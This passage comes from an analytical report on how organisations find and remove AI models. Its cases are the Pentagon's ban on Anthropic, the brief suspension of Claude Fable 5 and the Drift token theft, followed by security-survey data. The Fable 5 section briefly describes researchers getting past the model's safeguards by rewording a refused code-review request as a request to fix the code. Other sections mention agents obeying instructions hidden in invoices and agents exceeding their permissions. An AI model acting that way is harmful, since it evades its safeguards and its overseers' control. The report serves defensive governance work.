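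The government later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers in the California case told the court that the designation at issue there wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence, even to write software for a military system. They added that the department could still forbid this by other means. The Air Force laboratory, however, asked its contractors to find any use of Anthropic in their systems. A contractor whose engineers wrote code with Claude might therefore have complied with the designation, as government lawyers described it, and still have had to report and remove the tool.

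The contract clause containing the ban is also ambiguous. It prohibits use "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether that covers a radar-parts maker's use of payroll software with Claude inside to pay the engineers who work on the radar. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) raises this sort of case and suggests that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because they cannot tell which uses are banned.

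Meanwhile, according to R&D World, compliance teams were freezing new deployments of Claude and separating accounts and data by contract. Freezing is a sensible first step because it stops the list of deployments from growing while people compile it.

### Finding Claude in other companies' software

A contractor could usually identify the Claude accounts it paid for. Models embedded in other companies' software were harder to find, partly because, as Breaking Defense notes, many software companies subcontract to or partner with each other.

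The March memo required contractors to certify full compliance by the deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that Anthropic was gone from their entire supply chain (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). They might not even be able to rule out open-source code from Anthropic.

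Suppose a contractor tracks its repairs in a product from a small software firm. That firm bought its search feature from another company, which calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The contractor has no agreement with the search company and may not know that it exists. It has to ask the software firm, which has to ask the search company, so the certificate the contractor signs is only as reliable as their answers. If the search company later changes models, the certificate may become wrong even if the contractor has changed nothing.

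The department collected reports through an online form, so what it knew about contractors' use depended largely on what they knew and chose to report. Contractors also received certification requests in varying forms, according to the National Law Review. A company working for several parts of the military may therefore have had to answer differently worded questions about the same software.

The Department of Health and Human Services had an easier first step. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the department's deputy chief AI officer emailed staff the same day to say it would disable its enterprise Claude accounts. The department had given Claude to all its staff under a government-wide deal, so it knew about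 those accounts and could switch them off centrally. But disabling them wouldn't have removed Claude from software the department had bought from other companies.

### Rebuilding and recertifying

Maven was probably the hardest known case. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software.

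A workflow can depend on a model in ways its builder never wrote down. For example, it might use the model to extract five facts from a report and pass them to a program that loads them into a database. A new model might extract the same facts but label one differently. The program could then reject the record or, worse, store the fact under the wrong heading. Before relying on the new model, someone has to run old reports through it and compare its results with the old model's.

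Any replacement also needed approval for use on military networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The requesting unit also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. She also told officials to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, so the strongest cases for exemption were often among the systems due for removal first. Turner expected a flurry of requests, but there seems to be no public count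 of how many Davies received or granted.

### Staff who preferred to wait

Some people delayed because they didn't want to lose Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. An IT contractor said career IT staff hated the move because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Others complied because they feared for their careers, but thought the change wasteful. One official said staff now did some of Claude's former tasks by hand in programs such as Excel.

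The preference for Claude persisted into September. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The comparison reflected the tools available as well as the models. The official complained that users couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, or connect it to their inbox.

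Other people delayed because they expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another developer and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

Waiting could be a reasonable bet for a contractor. Suppose switching costs $1 million and the contractor sees a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. If it waits, it has a 60% chance of having to switch anyway, in a hurry. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the rush adds more than about $667,000 to the bill. But each contractor that reasoned this way made the deadline harder for the department to meet.

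### Where the seven months went

Nobody has published a breakdown of the time, and the different kinds of work overlapped. The sources allow only rough limits for each.

The evidence on finding Claude deployments consists of deadlines. The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. If the same period applied to the second memo, all contractors should have heard by early May, but the laboratory was still sending notices in July. It gave contractors 23 days to report, which shows how long it thought they needed, but not how long they took or how many deployments they missed.

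There is more evidence on how long replacement took. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir had finished by about 10 July, within 133 days of the announcement. By the department's account, the remaining 10% took until late September or early October. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the military could manage without it.

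Certification seems to have taken less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders expected. If the department did move all its classified work by 5 October, it approved the replacements in under eight months. But he was talking about replacing a whole system, and the department may have needed less to approve a new model inside a platform it had already certified. It may also have hurried the reviews, as Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked.

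It is unknown how much time resistance added. A developer who keeps building workflows on Claude delays its replacement and creates more workflows to replace, so the delay may lead to extra rebuilding work.

### The view that the swap is easy

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that it was easy to replace one model with another. The magazine reported that the replacement takes minutes, even on a classified network.

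This is plausible even if the whole process takes months. If a platform sends all its requests through a gateway, an engineer may only need to change a setting in the gateway. The rest takes much longer, according to the same article, because staff have to remove each integration separately and get the replacement through security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

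Kahn also worried about the period just after the swap. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and they may keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the switch hadn't disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael had said much the same, adding that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. The contractor who spoke to Reuters had found that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

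Sankar's company operates Maven and sells to the military, so he would be unlikely to announce that the change had hurt operations. The critics have interests too, since several built things with Claude or liked it. Both accounts could be accurate for different months. Staff may have done some tasks in Excel in the spring and had a good replacement by the autumn. Records of how the operations went would help settle this, but they are probably classified.

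### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a separate case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it didn't cover a company enforcing contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also said the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit with a real fear of sabotage.

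The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 26-1049). The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic did this when it trained restrictions into Claude. They accepted that its intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

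Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the phrase alongside the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful limits on the use of its product.

The law requires the defense secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to the National Law Review, the majority of judges accepted his choice of a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. So the department defended a total ban partly by arguing that working out where Claude was acceptable would take too long. The judges didn't estimate how long such a review would take. Under the ban, contractors still had to search their systems for Claude.

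The California decision didn't lift the ban because the two rulings concern different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) says contractors should still treat the ban as binding and look for both direct and indirect uses. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

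### How far the case applies to a company with a flaw

Orders took months to pass down through the Defense Department, and suppliers relied on Claude without their customers necessarily knowing. These findings are the most useful ones for a company because they have little to do with politics or secrecy. A large manufacturer or bank buys software through similar chains of suppliers and would probably have the same problems.

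The seven months are a poor guide to how long a company would need, because the department treated the removal as a planned migration. It kept using Claude throughout, including in a war, and required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. A company whose payment agent would obey hidden text in an invoice would have to restrict the agent the same day. The sudden withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a closer comparison.

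The department also needed less information than such a company would. Under a total ban, it had to know where Claude was present, but not which version it was or what it was authorised to do in each place. Kahn described the Claude that the military used in March as closer to a chatbot than to an agent, with no connection to weapons, so its authority may also have varied less across the department than it would in a company whose agents pay suppliers and deploy code.

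Staff would probably resist removing Claude less if someone showed them a working attack than if they thought the reason was political. Some might still wait, perhaps because they expected the developer to release a corrected version within days, and they might be right. On a classified network, even a corrected version might need a new security review, which most companies could do much faster.

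Because of secrecy, the public record doesn't show the most important number, which is how many Claude deployments the department had in February. Without it, nobody outside can work out what share the department had found by any given date, or whether it missed any.

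## Sudden restrictions: the Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and the Drift token theft

The Defense Department gave itself months to remove Claude, but customers of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, lost access to it in one evening in June 2026. In August 2025, customers of Drift, the sales-software company Salesloft's chat tool, learned that attackers had already used Drift's access to copy their data.

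### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Customers could use Fable 5 the same day through Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other services, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere in the world. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In Forrester's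 *Total Recall*, cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris says that Fable 5 refused a request to review code for security issues but accepted a request to fix the code. The method took several manual steps.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its customers would also have struggled to verify it. A large employer may have its staff's nationalities on file, but when one of its programs sends a request, the only identification is usually the program's key, which doesn't show whose work prompted the request.

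### What customers saw that evening

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived. By 9:59pm (almost 4am on Saturday in Frankfurt), programs calling Fable 5 were receiving an error directing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

The effect depended on how people used the model. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Someone who opened a chat on Saturday could therefore keep working, perhaps without noticing the change. A program that requested "claude-fable-5" by name got only the error, and unless its developers had built in a fallback, it would keep failing until someone edited it. Anthropic's statement doesn't explain what happened to sessions already running.

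Many programs respond to an error by trying again, which works when a server is briefly overloaded. tokenmixai (2026), in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, gives an example that makes five attempts and doubles the wait after each. The waits add up to 31 seconds, and at the end the model is still missing. The post recommends that programs treat a missing model as a reason to switch at once, and that they record both the model they requested and the one that answered. (TokenMix sells access to several developers' models through one address, so it benefits if customers prepare to switch.)

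All the other Claude models stayed available, so a company that knew only that it used Claude couldn't tell whether the withdrawal affected it. It needed to know which version each deployment used. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic retired two much older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and calls to those also began to fail. Claude errors in a company's logs that Monday could have come from the government's order, the routine retirement or both.

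Retirements like this happen regularly. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, after which every request to that model on Anthropic's own platform returned an error. A company can easily use each retirement to test its list of deployments, because any program that fails unexpectedly was either missing from the list or listed with the wrong version.

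The list can also go out of date without anyone at the company changing a model version. On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off at first. Unless an administrator opts out, Anthropic adds it to every role that already has a Fable model seven days after launch, and switches any Fable default to the new version. A company that took a week to compile its list could find that the default had changed before it finished.

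Gateways made a withdrawal easier to handle, but organisations still needed a list of where the model was used. The software company Optimizely said in an undated notice that it had switched off Fable 5 in its model gateway, on both the Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock routes. The gateway's automatic routing then skipped the model, but developers whose applications specified Fable 5 by name had to choose another model themselves. Optimizely attributed the change to a usage-policy matter with the supplier, so it may have been unrelated to the June order.

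### How much work stopped

NDTV reported that the withdrawal disrupted many businesses that relied on AI for critical operations. Ashish Tandon, founder of the security company Indusface, told NDTV that Indian enterprises had suffered "an operational shock". He told Business Standard that the government had revoked, within ninety minutes, a technology that hundreds of millions of people already used and ran in production.

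These claims are probably too strong. NDTV quoted five executives, and none named a business process that had stopped. It also attributed the figure of roughly 90 minutes to Anthropic, but neither of Anthropic's two posts contains it. Anthropic did describe Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which may count everyone who could have selected the model. Business Standard itself noted, citing TechCrunch, that developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with it.

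Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, thought substantial harm to large companies was unlikely. Many had Fable 5 for internal testing, but most had not yet made significant use of it in products or services. Forrester published this judgement on 15 June, before most companies could have counted their failures, so it is an informed guess too, but it is still the more plausible account. Few finance departments would let a three-day-old model release payments. The most likely exception is programming, where a developer can start using a new model on its release day and be halfway through a large task three days later.

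The short interval between launch and withdrawal limits what the case can show about older models. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model that companies had spent a year building into their software, the technical step would have been the same and might have taken the same few hours, but far more programs would have failed, including some whose builders had left. Forrester warned that the next suspension might not come so soon after a launch.

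### Forrester's advice

Forrester told companies to list every workflow that has a single model's name written into it. This list is narrower than a full inventory, and a company can start on it straight away by searching its source code and configuration files. The search will find the programs that will stop working when the model is withdrawn, but not employees who pick the model from a menu or suppliers' products that call it from the suppliers' own servers.

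Forrester advised companies to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials that details the AI models in their products, or for a separate AI-BOM. It also advised them to find out how each supplier chooses its models, when it changes them, how it will notify customers, and whether it has tested a replacement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to assess how far they had integrated the models.

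The question about replacements matters because a supplier may lose access to a model with no more warning than its customers get. The manufacturer's help-desk supplier, for example, might switch to a fallback model that keeps the product running but answers differently. Forrester notes that models behave differently, so routing work between them requires changes to the software's design as well as a second contract. If the supplier doesn't announce the change, the support department might not learn of it until someone notices an unusual refund.

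Forrester also recommended software layers that can send work to another developer's model, with fallbacks tested in advance. It advised against simply moving to a non-American supplier, since a European or Chinese model has its own export rules and government risks.

### The model that came back

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal. Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and said that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. A company with two routes to Fable 5 might therefore have regained access through one before the other.

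Fable 5 also behaved differently because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as potentially harmful. By Anthropic's account, the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A team that records its coding deployment as "Fable 5" is therefore running two models, and the split between them depends on what its developers ask for.

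### What the Drift tokens opened

In the Drift case, attackers misused access that customers had granted when they connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers stole the OAuth tokens behind these connections and the refresh tokens that renew them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that tracks hackers, found that the attackers had used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists the records taken: support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as AWS and the data-storage service Snowflake. Support cases can contain these because people sometimes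 paste a password or key into a message when they ask for help.

Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that his team knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". Fewer may have lost data.

Accounts from the security companies Field Effect and Wiz, together with Google's advisory, give the sequence of events.

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The attackers begin exporting data from Salesforce, or possibly earlier had access they hadn't yet used |
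| 9 August | They open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email integration |
| 18 August | Google's first advisory dates the thefts up to at least this day |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes every connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration |

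Salesloft stopped the known thefts from Salesforce within a day of confirming the breach. Salesforce then disabled its integrations with Salesloft's products, and Google later revoked the email tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. All three companies could do this without waiting for each customer to act.

Investigators initially believed that the breach affected only the Salesforce connections. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that by 29 August, Google was telling customers to treat the tokens for all Drift integrations as compromised. A customer who had closed its investigation on 20 August, when Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections, would have had to reopen it eight days later. By then, 19 days had passed since the attackers opened the mailboxes.

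### How customers could work out what Drift reached

Google advised customers to review every outside service connected to Drift, replace the credentials for those services, and check each service for unauthorised access. The first step was to list the connections in Drift's settings. In many companies, this would have fallen to a sales or marketing team, because the security team had never used the product.

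The second step was to find out what the attackers had taken. They had deleted the records of their Salesforce queries, but TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a summary of Google's advisory, notes that customers still had logs to examine.

Customers then had to search the same data that the attackers had searched, preferably finding the passwords and keys before the attackers did. Suppose an engineer at one customer had pasted an AWS key into a support case in 2023. Anyone checking Drift's permissions would see that it could read support cases, but not that reading this one gave access to a cloud account. The reachable authority of a deployment, as defined earlier for agents, therefore has to include the permissions attached to any working credential in the data it can read. Revoking Drift's token doesn't disable the AWS key, so someone has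 to find the key, replace it, and check what happened in the cloud account in the meantime.

### Limits that Microsoft and Meta chose

Customers can also restrict a model without any order or attack. The day after Fable 5 came out, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft had kept the model out of the version of GitHub Copilot that its own employees use. Anthropic requires customers' Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Microsoft's staff could still use other Claude models because those operated under rules that prevent such retention. Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry. The restriction covered one version of Claude for one group of users, and Microsoft could apply it by leaving the model off a menu.

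Microsoft had already decided to cancel Claude Code licences for thousands of engineers in the division responsible for Windows, Office and Teams. The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft restricts use of Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives the deadline as 30 June and the replacement as GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Fortune (2026) linked the decision to the scale and cost of use, and reported that Microsoft's agreement to sell Claude through Foundry would continue. The engineers were losing Claude Code but not necessarily Claude models, which The Verge found in Microsoft's internal Copilot that same month. If Microsoft had been worried about a flaw in Claude, cancelling Claude Code would not have removed the models from Copilot.

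Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta's internal guidelines strictly limit how engineers in its applied AI division use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Meta is building replacements for the two tools and doesn't want its staff to rely too heavily on the originals to do it. Turning access on or off is a poor way to enforce such a limit. The same request to fix a program may be acceptable in one project and forbidden in another, so managers have to know what each project is for.

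### What remains after the supplier acts

Anthropic could stop Fable 5 for every customer without knowing what any of them used it for. Salesloft could revoke Drift's connections to Salesforce in the same way. Such a fast cutoff is valuable when a flaw is dangerous, because it also reaches deployments that the customer has never recorded.

When a model is withdrawn, the customer still has to get the work done. Suppose the manufacturer's finance agent had run on Fable 5 with no fallback. It would have stopped matching invoices on Saturday morning, and nobody at Anthropic could have known that a supplier was due to be paid on Monday. The agent's account would have kept its permission to release payments. If an engineer had connected another model to the agent on Monday to clear the backlog, that model could have released payments from its first day, even if nobody had tested it on the company's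 invoices.

With an automatic fallback, the agent would have kept running over the weekend on Opus 4.8. That would have been convenient in June, when the customer's only problem was losing a model. It could be dangerous if the problem were a flaw that makes models obey instructions hidden in invoices, because the replacement might have the same flaw. There is some reason to worry about this, because in Anthropic's own tests after the withdrawal, Opus 4.8 and several other models, including some from other developers, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, and finding bugs is different from obeying hidden text. But a company that sets up fallbacks to keep its agents running should decide in advance which agents should stop instead, starting with those that can make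 payments.

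## What security staff report, and what measurements inside companies find

The Fable 5 and Drift cases show what happened to particular companies, while surveys and measurements give some idea of how other organisations would cope. The surveys record what security staff say they can find, trace and stop. The measurements are security companies' counts of the AI products and agents that their software detects inside customers' systems. Most of the companies behind the surveys and measurements sell ways of finding or controlling AI, so each figure needs careful interpretation.

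### How the answers fall as the questions narrow

When the question is broad, most security staff say they know what their AI is doing. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers mentioned earlier, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. But only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, according to Help Net Security. Since the same people answered both questions, at least two in five of those who claimed visibility could not audit everything their agents did. (Help Net Security doesn't name the survey's sponsor. The only person it quotes works for Illumio.)

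In a Delinea survey reported by Help Net Security, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents could access, but only 57% said they documented and enforced their policies well enough to understand what the tools were allowed to access. Fewer than one in five had caught the most recent case of an agent exceeding its limits as it happened, and respondents often needed a day or longer to detect it.

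In the same survey, 42% of respondents had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. When a flaw is found, a company in this position has to look for agents that finished their work months ago as well as those now running, because an old agent would still have its access if someone restarted it. A search limited to agents currently sending requests would miss the old ones.

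Salt Security, which sells software that protects the interfaces programs use to call one another, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. The company asked them how long they would need "to determine every action a specific AI agent took yesterday". Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reports that 15.7% said minutes and 64.5% said hours or days of manual work.

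This is an easier task than the chief executive's, because the respondent already knows which agent to look at and has to cover only one day. If the hypothetical manufacturer needed four hours per deployment, one person would need 240 hours, or six weeks, to reconstruct a single day for all 60. To find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw, the manufacturer would probably have to go back much further.

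| What respondents said they could do | Share | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how AI systems access data and other systems | 84% | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Help Net Security |
| See and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | The same 1,100 | Help Net Security |
| Always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to whoever authorised it | 36% | IT staff in Delinea's survey | Help Net Security |
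| Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Salt Security |
| Reconstruct everything an agent did yesterday within minutes | 15.7% | The same group of over 380 | Salt Security |
| Consistently trace every agent's full path, from instruction to outcome | 12.5% | The same group of over 380 | Salt Security |

The fall from 84% to 49% is the most reliable part of the table because both figures come from the same group of people. Across different surveys, the wording of even a broad question can change the answers a great deal. Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, surveyed 500 security practitioners in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. According to VentureBeat, 62% had no way to tell where their organisation used language models. So at most 38% could answer the first part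 of the chief executive's question, far fewer than the 84% who claimed visibility. In a study reported by AAP, two-thirds of organisations lacked "full visibility" into their agents, which could reasonably include some that would claim visibility if the question left out the word "full".

The 12.5% at the bottom of the table is low partly because agents call each other. In Salt's survey, 77% said their agents chained actions across other agents, tools and interfaces in sequences that no single team had designed. The manufacturer's finance and procurement agents formed such a chain when someone connected them. An engineer who checked only the finance agent's log might see that it had requested a correction to a supplier's details, but not that the procurement agent had responded by adding a new supplier.

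### Confident staff who had found unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 68% had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once. At least half of all respondents must therefore have had high confidence and also found agents they hadn't known about.

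The press release's headline claimed that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is a different finding, because an agent is no longer unknown once a company has discovered it. A company that searched thoroughly and found three agents may now have a complete list, while some of the 18% that found none may never have looked. The survey shows that most respondents' lists had been incomplete at some point in the year, but not how incomplete they still were in January.

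Someone who has found unknown agents several times in a year still has good reason to expect more. Of respondents, 59% said they monitored agents periodically (Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 2026, full report's page), and only 16% monitored them continuously (Simko, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, 2026). If a company checks every quarter, a new agent will run for about six weeks on average before the next check. If a flaw affecting that agent is reported in that time, the agent will be missing from the company's list even though the company has followed its own procedure.

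Respondents most often found unknown agents among internal automations and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by bought software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers (40% each). The people who built these agents knew about them, so a company could ask them. VentureBeat attributes the gap that Harness found to nobody having asked, and recommends surveying every department. A survey is cheap and may turn up agents that no software detects. But 76% of the employees in Delinea's survey said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, and some of them may not want to admit it. A company that needs a list the same day would probably get a better one if it promised not to punish anyone who came forward.

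A company can also overestimate how well it has limited the agents it knows about. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 48.5% in the same survey were "very confident". The 94% presumably includes people who were only somewhat confident. The gap between confidence and practice is 61 percentage points if they are counted and about 16 if they are not.

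### What each product can detect

Each security company's software covers only some of the routes by which a model can arrive.

Nudge Security's figures of 96.9% for OpenAI and 94.5% for Anthropic are shares of organisations in which its software observed any use, so one employee with a free account could count as much as a company-wide contract. The February edition, *AI adoption in practice* (Nudge Security, 2026), used the same measure and reported 96.0% for OpenAI and 77.8% for Anthropic. Much of Anthropic's rise of nearly 17 points is probably real, although Nudge's customer base may also have changed.

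The later edition also counts agents. Among organisations with at least one, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten, according to Help Net Security. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two. Someone looking for agents may therefore have to learn several administrator consoles, each with its own way of describing permissions.

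Nudge Security finds these agents in two ways. According to its announcement, since March 2026 it has offered to list agents on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Many other platforms had no good interface for this, so in May it updated its browser extension to record an agent when an employee views, lists or creates it. The extension does this only on supported platforms, which then included Atlassian Rovo, Zapier and Cursor Automations. Those three were later among the places where Nudge most commonly found agents, perhaps partly because it was looking there.

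The extension would probably miss an agent that an employee built last year and hasn't opened since, and nobody opens an agent that runs every night without problems.

Companies also have trouble seeing traffic between two cloud services, because it never crosses their own networks. Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67%, most commonly with Google Workspace. An integration shows that one service has permission to read data in another, but not what it has read. To find out which of the buyer's messages the purchasing platform read last night, the manufacturer would have to look for logs at the mail provider or the platform.

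Reco, which sells software for securing agents, analysed data from 62 large companies in financial services, healthcare, retail and telecommunications between 1 January and 1 August 2026. It found that 80% of AI tools ran without IT oversight, according to TechRadar's *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*. The companies had, however, authorised 79% of all their online software, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. Reco's "AI tools" include browser extensions and MCP servers, programs that use the Model Context Protocol standard to connect a model to data or other software.

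Reco's 80% is the share of AI tools without oversight, regardless of how much each is used. Suppose a company approves two AI products that 20,000 people use every day, and a few employees install eight browser extensions. Then 80% of its AI tools have no oversight, even though nearly all of its AI use is overseen. The extensions still matter if a model family has a flaw, since one of them may run on that family and read its user's email. But the 80% doesn't measure how much authority the unapproved tools have.

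CrowdStrike has published the most direct comparison of a company's own list of AI agents with what a search found. One customer had counted 150 agents, but CrowdStrike found over 500. Another had approved no agent development, but CrowdStrike found more than 70 active agents. Web filters sometimes gave customers a false sense of control by hiding how much unapproved AI was in use. CrowdStrike says its consultants have yet to meet an organisation with an accurate inventory.

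Both examples come from a post announcing a paid search service. A company that pays for a search probably suspects that its list is incomplete, so CrowdStrike's customers may have less complete lists than the average company. Some of the difference could also come from how agents were counted. If the customer listed a coding assistant once and CrowdStrike counted it on each of 300 laptops, the two numbers would differ by 299 even though the customer had missed no agents. Counting explains less in the second case, because a company that had approved no agents should have had none on any laptop.

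CrowdStrike's *Shadow AI Visibility Service* describes a search that covers laptops, servers, cloud platforms and online software. This is broader than Nudge's browser-based method, but it probably wouldn't reveal which models an outside law firm uses on its own computers.

Snyk, which sells software for finding security problems in code, measures the use of AI models by looking for calls to them in developers' code. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) covers about 1.39 million code repositories, where developers store their programs' files, from customers that had completed an AI-BOM scan since May 2026. Such a scan can find a call to Claude in a program that no employee opens in a browser, but it won't find an agent that someone built by clicking through menus, because the company's repositories contain no code for it.

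The manufacturer would therefore need several of these products. Snyk's scan would probably find the finance agent and the security tool, if their code is in a repository it covers. Nudge's software might find the buyer's agent, and CrowdStrike's might find the coding assistant on developers' laptops. All three could miss Claude in the help-desk product, so the annex to the contract would still be the best evidence of that deployment.

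### Why similar surveys disagree

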